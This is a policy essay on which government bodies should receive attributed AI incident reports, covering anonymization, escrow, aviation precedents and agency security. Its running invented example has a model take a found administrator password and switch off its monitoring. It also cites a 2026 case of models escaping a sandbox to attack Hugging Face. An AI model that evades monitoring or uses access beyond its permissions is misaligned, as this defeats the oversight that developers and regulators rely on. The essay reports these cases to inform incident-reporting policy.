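# Which government bodies should receive AI incident reports that name the developer

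## Attributed incident reports and the proposal to vet those who receive them

An AI incident report is a notice from a company to a public authority that something has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, with one of its AI models. Governments want these reports because the company usually sees the event first and knows the most about it. A report can name the company, or someone can remove the name before others read it. It is a fairly new question which government bodies should receive the named version. In 2024, ten researchers gave a partial answer, proposing that a government body should have to show certain qualities before it receives named reports, including the ability to keep sensitive information safe.

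### Developers, incidents and near misses

The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, lawmakers usually measure the computation used in training instead. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All frontier developers, large or not, must report incidents.

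What they have to report is less settled, and an invented case helps show why. Halden Labs, a frontier developer, assigns its model Corvid 4 an internal coding job. The model finds an administrator password in a log file and uses it to switch off the job's monitoring software. An engineer notices after 40 minutes and stops the job. Nobody is hurt, and nothing outside the company breaks.

Is that an incident? Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, would say yes. They count as incidents both the events that caused harm and the events that could have caused harm but did not, and they call the second kind near misses. They also concede that nobody had reached a consensus definition as of July 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, draws the line elsewhere. In its framework,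 which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, an "incident" has to lead to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". So Halden has had an incident on the first definition and a hazard on the second. (Confusingly, Wei and Heim use "hazard" for something earlier, the flaw in a system that makes an incident possible.)

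California's definition is narrower than either. A "critical safety incident" there is one of four things, and three of them require actual harm:

- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
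- a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Halden might have to report under the last item. But switching off a monitor is not obviously deception, and "catastrophic" means a single event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI agents that misbehave, says that nearly all the real incidents it discusses appear to fall outside California's definition, though deciding any one case would take a separate legal analysis.

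Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI is like medicine in this respect, a reporting system that ignores near misses misses most of what there is to learn. Near misses should also count as incidents when deciding who may read reports, because a near miss can still embarrass the company it names even though it has no victims.

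### One report in three forms

The reports can be short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. The list does not include the developer's name, though a company that reports on its own model presumably identifies itself by filing.

The OECD form is longer, with 29 fields, of which Perset and colleagues make seven mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role in the event, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The field for the organisation that developed or deployed the system is optional. But submitters must state their own affiliation, so Halden's safety team would name Halden on the form, while an outside researcher who came across the same event could leave the company out.

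An incident report can circulate in three versions. An attributed report names the developer. An anonymized report describes the same event but omits the developer's name and identifying details. An aggregated report includes the event only in totals, so no single case is visible. The examples below show Halden's incident in each form.

| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Attributed | On 3 March, Halden Labs' model Corvid 4, working on an internal coding job, took an administrator password from a log file and switched off the monitoring software for 40 minutes. An engineer stopped the job. No harm outside the company. |
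| Anonymized | A frontier model on an internal job used a password it had found to switch off monitoring software for less than an hour. Staff stopped the job. No harm outside the company. |
| Aggregated | Developers reported eleven incidents this year. In four of them a model interfered with monitoring. None of the four caused harm outside the company. |

An official who receives the attributed version can call Halden, ask for the logs and find out whether Corvid 3 did the same thing last year. If she receives the anonymized version, she learns that models sometimes do this and can warn other developers, but she doesn't know which developer to call. With the aggregated version, she can see any trend.

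The anonymized version omits the company's name, as well as the date, the model and the exact duration, because a well-informed reader could use those details to identify the company. Such a reader may still guess correctly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, recommends going further by removing all narrative text and using only categories coarse enough that each one holds a sufficient number of reports, though this loses detail.

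Different recipients can hold all three versions at the same time. In California, developers file with the Office of Emergency Services. From 2027, that office must send the governor and the legislature a yearly report containing only "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. Wei and Heim would probably call the first step confidential reporting, rather than open reporting or anonymous reporting, where only the reporter knows who reported. They found little research on anonymity for companies that must report by law. They add that most mandatory systems for companies appear to be open or confidential in practice, so someone in government normally knows the company's name.

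### Why it matters whether reporting is voluntary

The Frontier Model Forum complains in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that people conflate three different activities. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Information sharing, in the Forum's usage, is an ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society that depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notification from a company to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. A law or an order usually compels it, although companies can also report voluntarily. Incident response is the work of containing the event and recovering from it, which the developer's own staff mostly do.

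Halden could do all three in a week. Its engineer would stop the job and change the password (response), its lawyers would notify the authority (reporting), and its safety team would tell counterparts elsewhere that models pick up stray passwords (sharing).

Vetting the recipient works differently in each setting. When a company shares information with government voluntarily, the company decides which agencies receive it. Halden can ask an agency how it stores documents and what its officials may do with them, and can share nothing if it dislikes the answers. The Forum's members share information with one another on similar terms. Under an agreement they signed in March 2025, a company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes.

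Where the law compels the report, Halden has no such leverage. The statute names the recipient, and a company that withheld its report because it distrusted the agency's servers would be breaking the law. Somebody else has to vet the agency, perhaps the legislature before it picks the recipient, or another official before the agency starts to take reports. An agency that fails a voluntary test receives no reports, but under a compulsory scheme the duty to report remains, so the state has to find another recipient or decide how much this one may see.

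The Frontier Model Forum has a stake in this question because its members are the companies that would have to report. It prefers narrow definitions for mandatory reporting, with voluntary channels for most near misses. In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the same month, it added that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. One can discount the Forum's preference and still accept its distinction between mandatory and voluntary reporting. The Forum also points out that an authority with a mechanism for receiving reports may still have no capacity to act on them.

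### The proposal of Kolt and colleagues

The idea that government recipients should have to qualify comes from *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The paper appeared as a preprint in April 2024 and at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, that October. Two of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Noam Kolt, the first author, did his work on the paper there. That may help explain why the paper takes developers' worries about reputation and liability so seriously.

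Under the framework, developers would report three kinds of information. The first concerns development and deployment: training runs, architecture, data, and how people use the models. Only government would receive it. The second concerns risks and harms, and includes incident reports, explicitly covering near misses. The third concerns mitigations, such as safeguards and security practices. Government, other developers, and independent experts from academia and civil society would receive the second and third kinds. Other developers would receive them only if they contributed reports themselves, a rule that Kolt and colleagues call reciprocity.

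Officials might then consult government specialists in national security or public health, question the developer further, ask for new safety tests or recommend changes to regulatory standards. They would probably need to know which developer was involved to question it.

For government recipients the paper lists four "key characteristics", each with a definition:

1. Information security is the "capacity to protect highly sensitive information" and to keep anyone from spreading or misusing it.
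2. Technical competence is the "ability to understand, analyze, and draw conclusions from" what developers report, which includes expertise in the field concerned.
3. Governance capacity means having the "organizational resources and legal authority" to devise policy responses and put them into effect.
4. Independence means having the "incentives and motivation" to carry out those responses "systematically and impartially".

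The definitions require more than their labels suggest. Security covers misuse as well as leaks, so an agency whose own staff exploit a report has failed even if no outsider ever sees it. Governance capacity requires legal authority as well as money and people. Independence concerns what an agency does with a report once it has one, so an office that is formally independent of ministers could still fall short if it lacks any motivation to act.

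These criteria address obstacles that the paper identifies to its own framework. Recipients may misuse what they receive, or may be unable to protect, analyze or respond to it. The paper names candidates, including the US AI Safety Institute (then part of NIST), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Federal Trade Commission and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but it does not assess them against the criteria or claim that any existing body meets them. It describes the four characteristics in combination as a "new 'muscle'" that governments have yet to develop.

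Two further mechanisms determine who sees what. The first is differential disclosure, which gives different recipients different parts of the information. Its main use is to keep commercial secrets from competitors. An incident report would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Kolt and colleagues also apply the idea within government, where a developer might disclose a dangerous capability to "some (rather than all)" of the participating agencies. They think specialist bodies may be the better recipients in their own fields. If Corvid 4 turned out to be good at designing pathogens, Halden could tell a biosecurity agency but not the consumer-protection office.

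The other mechanism is anonymized reporting, which removes anything that identifies the developer from certain information that could damage its reputation. The paper calls this "probably more appropriate" for reports to other developers and outside experts than for reports to government. It says government actors who "demonstrate the characteristics set out above" should receive "de-anonymized versions" of what developers disclose, meaning versions attributed to the developer. The only characteristic it singles out is "reliable information security". The April preprint by Kolt and colleagues has the same sentence and substantially the same four definitions, so the review between the two versions did not change this recommendation.

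### What the sentence leaves open

Taken literally, the sentence says only that bodies with the four characteristics should get the names, and leaves open what other bodies should get. But the condition would be pointless if it excluded nobody, so the natural reading is that a body that falls short gets the anonymized version or perhaps no report at all, though Kolt and colleagues do not say which.

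The paper also sets no level for any of the four characteristics. It does not specify how much security counts as "reliable", or whether technical competence requires a staff of machine-learning engineers or just one official who knows which experts to consult. The key characteristics "include" these four, so there may be others. It is unclear whether excellent security could make up for weak legal authority, or whether a body must meet every requirement. "Demonstrate" implies that someone will judge the evidence, but the paper does not specify who. It could be the developer, the agency's own auditors, a court or a legislature. There is also no procedure for an agency that never qualifies, or for one that qualifies and then suffers a breach while holding attributed reports.

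The sentence appears among the mechanisms for voluntary reporting, where the developer can always decline to take part. For compulsory reporting, which California has since enacted, Kolt and colleagues instead propose legal protection for companies that report, penalties for those that misreport, and funding for agencies to build capacity. They would therefore strengthen a weak agency, but they do not say whether it should see developers' names in the meantime.

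This is not much of a criticism of a paper that set out to sketch a framework, but it does mean that nobody could apply the test as it stands. If an emergency-management office, a technical institute and a legislative committee all asked for Halden's report, it is unclear what each would have to show, and to whom, before receiving the copy that names Halden.

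## What the developer's name adds and how well it can be hidden

Kolt and colleagues put their condition on receiving developers' names into a single sentence and do not spell out an argument for it. The obstacles they list elsewhere suggest one:

1. Some of what an agency might do with an incident report requires the developer's name.
2. Disclosing the name can harm the developer or the public.
3. How much harm to expect depends on which agency holds the report.
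4. So whether an agency gets the name should depend on the agency too.

The conclusion depends on a judgment that the harm avoided is worth the work left undone, and that judgment will differ between a bug the developer fixed last year and a model that is still misbehaving. The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that removing the name from a report hides the developer. If an informed reader can guess the name, an agency that fails the test more or less has it anyway.

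### Work that needs the name

An official who wants to understand an incident needs the attributed copy of the report to know whom to ask. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what its authors would want to know about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. They would ask how hard it was to get out of the sandbox (the isolated computing environment meant to contain the models), what prompts and incentives the researchers had given the models, how these models differed from the ones the public uses, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. The short reports that state laws require would leave most of these questions open, so the official would have to ask the developer.

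A repair is even harder to check without the name. Suppose Halden Labs reports, after the Corvid 4 incident, that it has removed all passwords from its log files. An inspector can confirm this only by looking at Halden's files.

Names also help an agency see when one company keeps having the same problem. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, describe the company's own account of the July break-in, published on 26 August. An internal team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. If OpenAI had filed a near-miss report in May and another report in July, both without its name, the agency could not have told whether the two similar reports came from one developer with a persistent problem or two developers with one problem each.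 The agency needs to know which, because it would be sensible to inspect a single developer with a persistent problem, while separate problems at two developers might call for a warning to the whole industry.

The developer's name also helps agencies count incidents accurately. A break-in can produce two reports, one from the developer and one from the victim. If both leave out names and exact dates, an agency may log two break-ins. One duplicate hardly matters among thousands of reports, but if only ten incidents occur in a year, it inflates the count by a tenth.

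Some of these jobs need the name more than others. Repairs require it, because an inspector has to go to a particular building. Questions can go through an intermediary who knows the company and relays the answers. An agency can spot repeats and duplicates within one company's reports if it knows they come from the same company, even if it doesn't know which one. Agencies therefore need names for only some of these tasks, which leaves room for arrangements between full attribution and full anonymity.

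Knowing the developer's name doesn't guarantee answers either. OpenAI's role was already public when researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the July break-in. But according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation, limited it to the week of the attack and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers for this reason.

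### Four harms from disclosure

Kolt and colleagues list damage to reputation, legal liability, loss of intellectual property and misuse by malicious actors among the obstacles to reporting. Removing the developer's name greatly reduces some of these obstacles but has very little effect on others.

Reputational harm depends almost entirely on the name, since a report that "a frontier model switched off its monitoring software" embarrasses no particular company. It isn't obvious that government should protect Halden from embarrassment, because if Halden's controls are poor, its customers have good reason to want to know. The better argument for discretion is that a company that expects bad publicity may look less hard for problems and, where reporting is voluntary, may not report them. Arnold and Llerena point out that under voluntary reporting, the companies that offer information attract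 more scrutiny than the ones that don't.

Legal exposure works similarly, since a plaintiff needs somebody to sue. Kolt and colleagues worry that a duty to disclose test results would deter some developers from testing rigorously. Wei and Heim add that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. They also cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery in court. This is weak evidence about AI developers, because physicians may respond differently from corporations and may not do what they say they would. But anyone injured by Corvid 4 would need Halden's name to claim compensation.

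Trade secrets are mostly in the body of the report. If Halden describes a new training method, a competitor can copy it without knowing who invented it. Removing the technical detail protects the secret much better than removing the developer's name.

A report harms the public most directly when it helps attackers. If it describes an unrepaired weakness and names the company, an attacker learns what to try and where. Without the name, the attacker still knows what to try, and if there are only seven developers, can try it on each of them. The danger shrinks once the developer has fixed the weakness, whether or not the report names the developer.

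Anonymizing a report therefore protects a company's image and legal position better than it protects public safety, which somewhat weakens the safety argument for anonymizing.

### Why it matters who receives the report

If an agency stores reports on a badly defended server, then attackers may read them. If it also brings prosecutions, its own staff may use them against the developer, and no leak is necessary. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted this about itself in the 1970s. When it wanted pilots to report their own mistakes, it asked the space agency NASA to collect the reports, because it recognized that its enforcement role would put people off, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. (AOPA is an association of aircraft owners and pilots.)

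So the recipient matters, but the FAA's case also shows that agencies can't be neatly ranked from safe to unsafe. The legal authority that Kolt and colleagues ask for also makes developers nervous. Wei and Heim observe that those who report incidents may place more trust in agencies without regulatory power, and that regulators sometimes have an incentive not to seek reports that would reflect badly on them.

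The content and age of a report also matter. A three-year-old account of a flaw that Halden fixed within a day could go to a fairly careless office with little risk. The rule should therefore include conditions on the report as well as on the agency.

### How easily a reader can guess the name

In an illustrative case with invented numbers, an agency receives an anonymized report that a model working on an internal job used a password it had found to switch off monitoring software. Seven developers could have filed the report. A reader with no other information would give each a probability of 1/7, or about 14%.

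But this reader follows the industry. She knows that developer A runs a great many internal coding agents and has written about the kind of monitoring software involved. She asks how likely a report with these details would be if A had filed it, and puts the figure at 0.9. For developer B, which does some similar work, she says 0.3. For each of the other five she says 0.05. (These figures need not add up to one, because each answers a separate question.) Bayes' rule then tells her to multiply each developer's starting probability by its figure and divide by the sum for all seven. The 1/7 cancels, which leaves for A:

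0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3 + 5 × 0.05) = 0.9 / 1.45 ≈ 0.62

| Developer | Probability before reading | How well the details fit | Probability after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 0.9 | 62% |
| B | 14% | 0.3 | 21% |
| Each of the other five | 14% | 0.05 | 3% |

The report doesn't name a developer, but A has gone from one of seven suspects to the likely culprit. This evidence would not be enough in court, but it may satisfy a journalist or a competitor. Anonymity can also hurt an innocent developer in a way that a named report would not. The reader has a 38% chance of being wrong, in which case A is suspected of another company's incident and may have trouble clearing itself unless someone reveals who really filed the report.

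The person who anonymizes the report can make A harder to identify by removing detail. If all that remains is "a model interfered with its monitoring", the fit might be 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for each of the others, and A's probability drops to about 21%, not far above where it started. But a report that vague is almost no use to other developers. Any detail that would help them fix their own systems also tends to narrow down which developer the report is about.

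Kolt and colleagues briefly acknowledge that anonymization may be difficult where readers can infer the developer from the evaluations it ran. Such inferences are possible because developers favor particular tests.

A detailed anonymized report may need nearly the same protection as one that names the developer, so it may not be safe to give to bodies that aren't trusted with the named version. Someone who steals it from a careless office gets the full technical account and a better than even chance of identifying the developer. Totals, such as those California will publish each year, are safer if they cover more than one incident.

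### The Hugging Face breach

The calculation assumes that the reader has only the report and some general knowledge, but real incidents leave other traces. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published a blog post on 16 July. It disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, without saying which company's agent it was.

The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, drawing on Reuters, reports that OpenAI employees found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI and Hugging Face first communicated around 20 July, by which time Hugging Face had brought in the FBI. On 21 July, five days after the victim's post, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

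For those five days, the public had something close to an anonymized incident report, which named the victim but not the developer. This is a hard case for any scheme that hides names.

One difficulty with hiding the developer's name is that the developer does not control all the evidence. Suppose OpenAI had filed a carefully anonymized report with an agency on 20 July. Anyone who read it could have matched it to Hugging Face's post, and from the next day anyone could have matched both to OpenAI. If OpenAI had stayed silent, an investigator or a former employee might still have revealed the connection later. Removing the victim's name as well would have helped only if readers could not recognize the year's most discussed AI incident from the rest of the description.

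As far as public accounts show, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew the developer's name at first, so a victim's report on 16 July could not have included it, however trustworthy the agency. Rules about who may see the name have no effect until someone identifies the developer, which in this case took a search of OpenAI's own logs.

The developer's name was also secret for only a short time after OpenAI knew it. If the company had reported confidentially as soon as its staff found the clues, the agency would have known two or three days before the public. That might have helped an agency trying to stop further damage. A report on the events of late May would have helped more, because it could have arrived weeks before the break-in. After 21 July the name no longer needed protection, but the technical details that OpenAI had not yet published still did. By then, any test for who may receive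 reports would have determined only who could see those details.

It is doubtful that the law required OpenAI to report anything. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the break-in arguably falls outside the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. They propose broader reporting duties, and suggest that laws could let companies anonymize and aggregate their reports so that those that look for problems aren't punished for it. This is hard to reconcile with their own list of questions, because an agency that held only an anonymized total wouldn't know which company to ask. They would presumably reply that authorities should be able to investigate serious cases further, but an authority can only do that if it can trace the report to the company.

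### Keeping a way back to the name

One such path is a stable pseudonym. Halden becomes "Developer 4" on every report it files, and a registrar keeps the list that links numbers to companies. An agency that never sees the list can still notice that Developer 4 has had three monitoring failures since spring. It can send questions to the registrar, who forwards them to Halden.

Unfortunately, the pseudonym helps people who want to guess the name just as much. In the example of the seven developers, a second report might arrive under the same number, with details that fit each company exactly as well as before. If the two sets of details are independent evidence, the reader squares each company's probability and rescales the results to total 100%, which raises A's probability from 62% to about 89%. A third such report raises it to 96%. If the developer behind any one of the reports becomes publicly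 known, as OpenAI's part in the July break-in did, readers can identify the developer in every other report under that number. The registrar can limit the damage by issuing new numbers every year, but then nobody outside the registrar's office can see a failure that recurs from one year to the next.

Identity escrow goes further by fixing in advance the conditions for revealing the name. Halden sends its report to the agency and sends its name separately to an escrow holder, perhaps a court or an auditor. The holder gives the agency the name only if a specified event occurs, such as a death, a second similar report from the same company within twelve months, or Halden's failure to answer a relayed question within three days.

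The main difficulty is choosing the trigger for releasing the name, which has to be specific and something people can check without knowing the name. "Serious risk to the public" would lead to arguments over whether it had been met, just when the agency most needed to contact the developer. The trigger also determines which names stay sealed. "Harm to anyone outside the company" would have released OpenAI's name as soon as it filed a report on the Hugging Face break-in, while "death or bodily injury", the threshold in parts of California's definition, would have kept it sealed. Severity is often unclear in the first days, so some escrow holders would need the discretion to release a name early, and developers would then want to know a good deal about who held that discretion.

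With escrow, the holder of the names, rather than the agency, has to prove that it can protect them, and a thief who breaks into the holder's records gets every name at once. Two institutions can each hold part of the key that unlocks the names, so that neither can open the records alone, but release is then slower because both have to act.

A simpler arrangement puts a trusted third party between the companies and the regulator. The third party receives the full reports, asks the companies any follow-up questions, removes the names and passes the rest to the regulator. American aviation has two well-known schemes that work roughly this way.

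### How aviation keeps names from the regulator

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this accident. NASA has run the system since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

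Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports voluntarily. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine several reports of one event into a single record and may telephone a reporter to clear up a point. Once the analysis is finished, they return the strip that carries the reporter's name to the reporter, remove all identifying data and destroy the original. This order lets NASA use identities while it needs them and ensures that no one, including NASA, can look them up afterwards.

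ASRS analysts remove the names of companies as well as people, and NASA states that the program has never exposed a reporter's identity. To encourage reporting, the FAA generally waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who files within ten days of an inadvertent violation, unless the event involved a crime or an accident, or the pilot has a recent violation on record.

As of April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. AOPA said in 2018 that only about 7% of reports reach the public database. ASRS cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends the alert to those who can act on it and relies on their cooperation.

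The other scheme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), handles data from airlines. The FAA and the industry launched it in 2007, and the research organization MITRE has operated it for them. It combines written reports from crews with data from flight recorders. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that airlines removed crew and company identifiers before sending their data to MITRE. Each airline could still see its own figures through a portal and compare them with the average for similar airlines, so the system presumably kept some link between airline and data. Under ASIAS's published principles, no other participant can open an airline's data directly, and nobody may use the information to punish.

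ASIAS has achieved very high participation. McCollum's MITRE article, *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, counts 46 airlines that cover over 99% of US airline operations. The tradeoff is that the government can make only limited use of the data. At the time of the 2013 audit, the FAA had only about 70 accounts with access to confidential data, and its inspectors could not use those data to oversee airlines. In the auditors' survey of inspectors and analysts, 216 of the 292 who knew something about ASIAS (74%) said that national trends from the confidential data would improve their oversight.

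Those inspectors asked for trends, not the names of airlines. The FAA had promised to share the trends by 2010, then moved the date to 2015. When the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) looked again, inspectors still had no access to them. When an agency restricts access to protect names, it seems to end up withholding other information too.

Even a mature system can leave data unused. The NTSB (2026), which investigates US transport accidents, listed a lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the failings of the FAA and the Army before the 2025 midair collision near Washington. This suggests that collecting reports confidentially is easier than sharing and analyzing them, though the finding was not about removing names.

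### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most obvious difference is group size. If the earlier calculation used the same figures for A and B but included 46 companies instead of seven, with 0.05 for each of the other 44, A's probability after one report would be about 26% instead of 62%. The group is far larger for ASRS because its reporters are individuals. Airline and air taxi pilots alone filed 4,695 reports in February 2026.

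The value of a name also depends on who owns what needs fixing. NASA classed more than half of the alerts it issued from 2014 to 2023 under airports, air traffic control or navigation. When a pilot reports a confusing taxiway marking, the airport can repaint it without knowing which airline the pilot flies for. But if Halden reports that Corvid 4 switched off its monitoring, both the model and the monitoring setup belong to Halden. Some AI incidents will resemble the taxiway case, such as a flaw in software that every developer uses, and the aviation model should work well for those. In many others, the problem will be in the reporting developer's own system, so identifying the developer also identifies where the problem is.

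Wei and Heim are skeptical for further reasons. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, the industry has almost no labor unions like those that help run one of the FAA's other programs, and the close cooperation between regulator and industry seen in aviation might become regulatory capture in AI. The ASRS model has not always worked well even within transport. NASA runs a version of it for the railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

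The early history of ASIAS partly answers the worry about the small number of developers. The FAA (2021) told Congress that the program began with only a few carriers, though accounts differ on how many. McCollum reports that four airlines agreed to share data in 2007, ASIAS says seven signed, and the DOT Office of Inspector General counts 11 original members. Whichever count is right, the program started with about as few members as there are leading AI developers.

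But even in that first year those airlines supplied data from a few hundred thousand flights, so a single bad landing was hard to pick out. They also had an operator that kept competitors from seeing their files, and frontier developers could hire one too. But if the whole industry reports a dozen incidents a year, anyone who reads the individual reports will have a fair idea of which developer each one came from, so most of the protection has to come from limiting who reads them.

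## Reliable information security

If most of the protection has to come from limiting who reads incident reports, the body that receives them must be able to enforce that limit on its own computers and among its own staff. Kolt and colleagues call this "reliable information security" but do not specify a standard for it. Governments have set and tested security requirements for themselves for decades, with uneven results, so an agency's official status is weaker evidence of good security than a developer would hope.

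### What the criterion asks for

US federal law divides information security into three parts. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the information. Integrity means nobody can improperly change or destroy it. Availability means people with permission can access it when they need it.

An incident report can suffer failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability, though arguments about developers' names nearly always concern confidentiality. If a rival reads the attributed report on Corvid 4, Halden Labs has lost confidentiality. If someone takes a bribe to change "40 minutes" to "4 minutes", or to delete an earlier report that would have shown a pattern, integrity fails; the reports stay confidential, but the agency will draw the wrong conclusion. If ransomware locks the database on the day another model evades its monitoring, availability fails, and the agency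 can't look up what Halden did last time.

The threat comes from staff as well as outsiders. The *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report* (2024), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), counts 32,211 security incidents at federal agencies in fiscal year 2023. The largest category, with 12,261 incidents (38%), was authorized users breaking their organization's rules. About 99% of all incidents were unsubstantiated or inconsequential, so most of these violations were not leaks. Still, OMB infers that many agencies can detect such violations but have no automatic way to prevent them.

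Legally required disclosures are a separate matter from security. An agency with perfect security may still have to release a report under a public-records law, which is a problem of legal confidentiality.

Reliable security must last, but each assessment covers only a limited period. *USAID Implemented an Effective Information Security Program*, a report by the aid agency's office of inspector general (OIG), its independent watchdog, reached its favorable finding as of April 14, 2025, the last day agency staff supplied information. Security can also worsen from one year to the next. SBA OIG's *Report 26-10* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration had improved in one of ten areas and regressed in three.

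Even a long record without breaches is limited evidence that an agency is secure. Suppose a good agency has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year and a poor one has a 10% chance. The probability of ten years without a breach is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, for the good agency and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, for the poor one. Someone who began at even odds should therefore be only about 70% confident, after ten years without a breach, that the agency is a good one. A new AI office has no such record, and an agency may have a clean record only because it never noticed an intruder. The record therefore has to include regular tests by people who try to break in.

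A government body has reliable information security if independent tests over several years show that it can keep incident reports confidential, accurate and accessible despite attacks by anyone likely to want them, including its own staff.

### What there is to protect

In their appendices, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could report cybersecurity information such as full accounts of thefts of model weights, leaks by insiders, the results of penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in) and evidence that a model can find and exploit software flaws. They would reserve some information for government, including known weaknesses in the developer's own hardware and software, its reasons for using those products anyway, and the locations of its data centers.

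The short notice that California asks for would contain far less. But an official who follows up will receive more information in attachments, emails and notes of phone calls, which also need protection.

| What the agency holds | What could go wrong | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and attachments | A thief learns how to exploit a flaw that Halden hasn't fixed | A system separate from the office network, encryption, a deletion date |
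| The list that links reports to developers | One theft identifies every company | Storage apart from the reports, access for a few named people |
| The submission portal | An intruder reads reports as they arrive, or files false ones | Fast software updates, strong login checks, prompt transfer of files off the portal |
| Email | Questions and replies repeat what the report said | A rule that the substance stays in the secure system |
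| Analysts' notes and drafts | An analyst writes down which developer she suspects | The same access rules and logs as for the reports |
| Contractors' systems | A firm with weaker defenses holds a copy | Matching contract terms, inspections, a duty to give notice of breaches |

These are ordinary controls, but they are hard to apply everywhere the information goes. An agency that keeps reports in a well-defended database and then discusses them by email has protected only the database copy. Kolt and colleagues want developers, when sending disclosures to an agency, to apply the same high-level security that experts have advised them to use internally.

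Need-to-know access means an official can open a report only if her current work requires it, so the analyst who handles Halden's reports can't browse those of its competitors. Staff vetting should cover ties to the industry as well as criminal records, since a former Halden engineer may still have friends at the company, own shares in it or hold a grudge against it.

Logs record who opened which file and when. Without them, an agency that discovers an intruder can't tell Halden whether the intruder read its report. Federal agencies were due to reach the most advanced logging level by August 2023, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that only three of 23 had done so. Seventeen were at the lowest level, as HSToday reported. A Trump administration memo has since replaced the earlier logging rules, according to CyberScoop, so these figures measure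 compliance with the old rules.

Deletion is the only control that still protects information after an intruder has got past all the others. NASA's aviation reporting system goes furthest, destroying its record of the reporter's identity once the analysis is finished. An AI agency that wants to spot repeated failures can't go that far, but it could delete the technical attachments after confirming a repair and keep a short record of what happened and to whom.

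Prompt notice of a breach limits the damage when other controls fail. If the agency tells Halden within a day that someone has copied its report, Halden can fix any weakness the report described before an attacker exploits it.

### Matching defenses to attackers

No agency can defend everything against everyone, so how well it protects a particular report should depend on who would try to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), published by the research organization RAND, defines five security levels, each describing a system that can probably stop a given class of attacker.

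| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-level institutions on a routine operation | A hundred people for a year, up to $10 million |
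| 5 | The most capable of those institutions on a top priority | A thousand people for years, up to $1 billion |

RAND designed the security levels for developers that guard model weights, and only part of the framework applies to agencies that guard incident reports. Its ranking of attackers by capability applies well, because a state intelligence service has the same staff and money whether it wants weights or reports.

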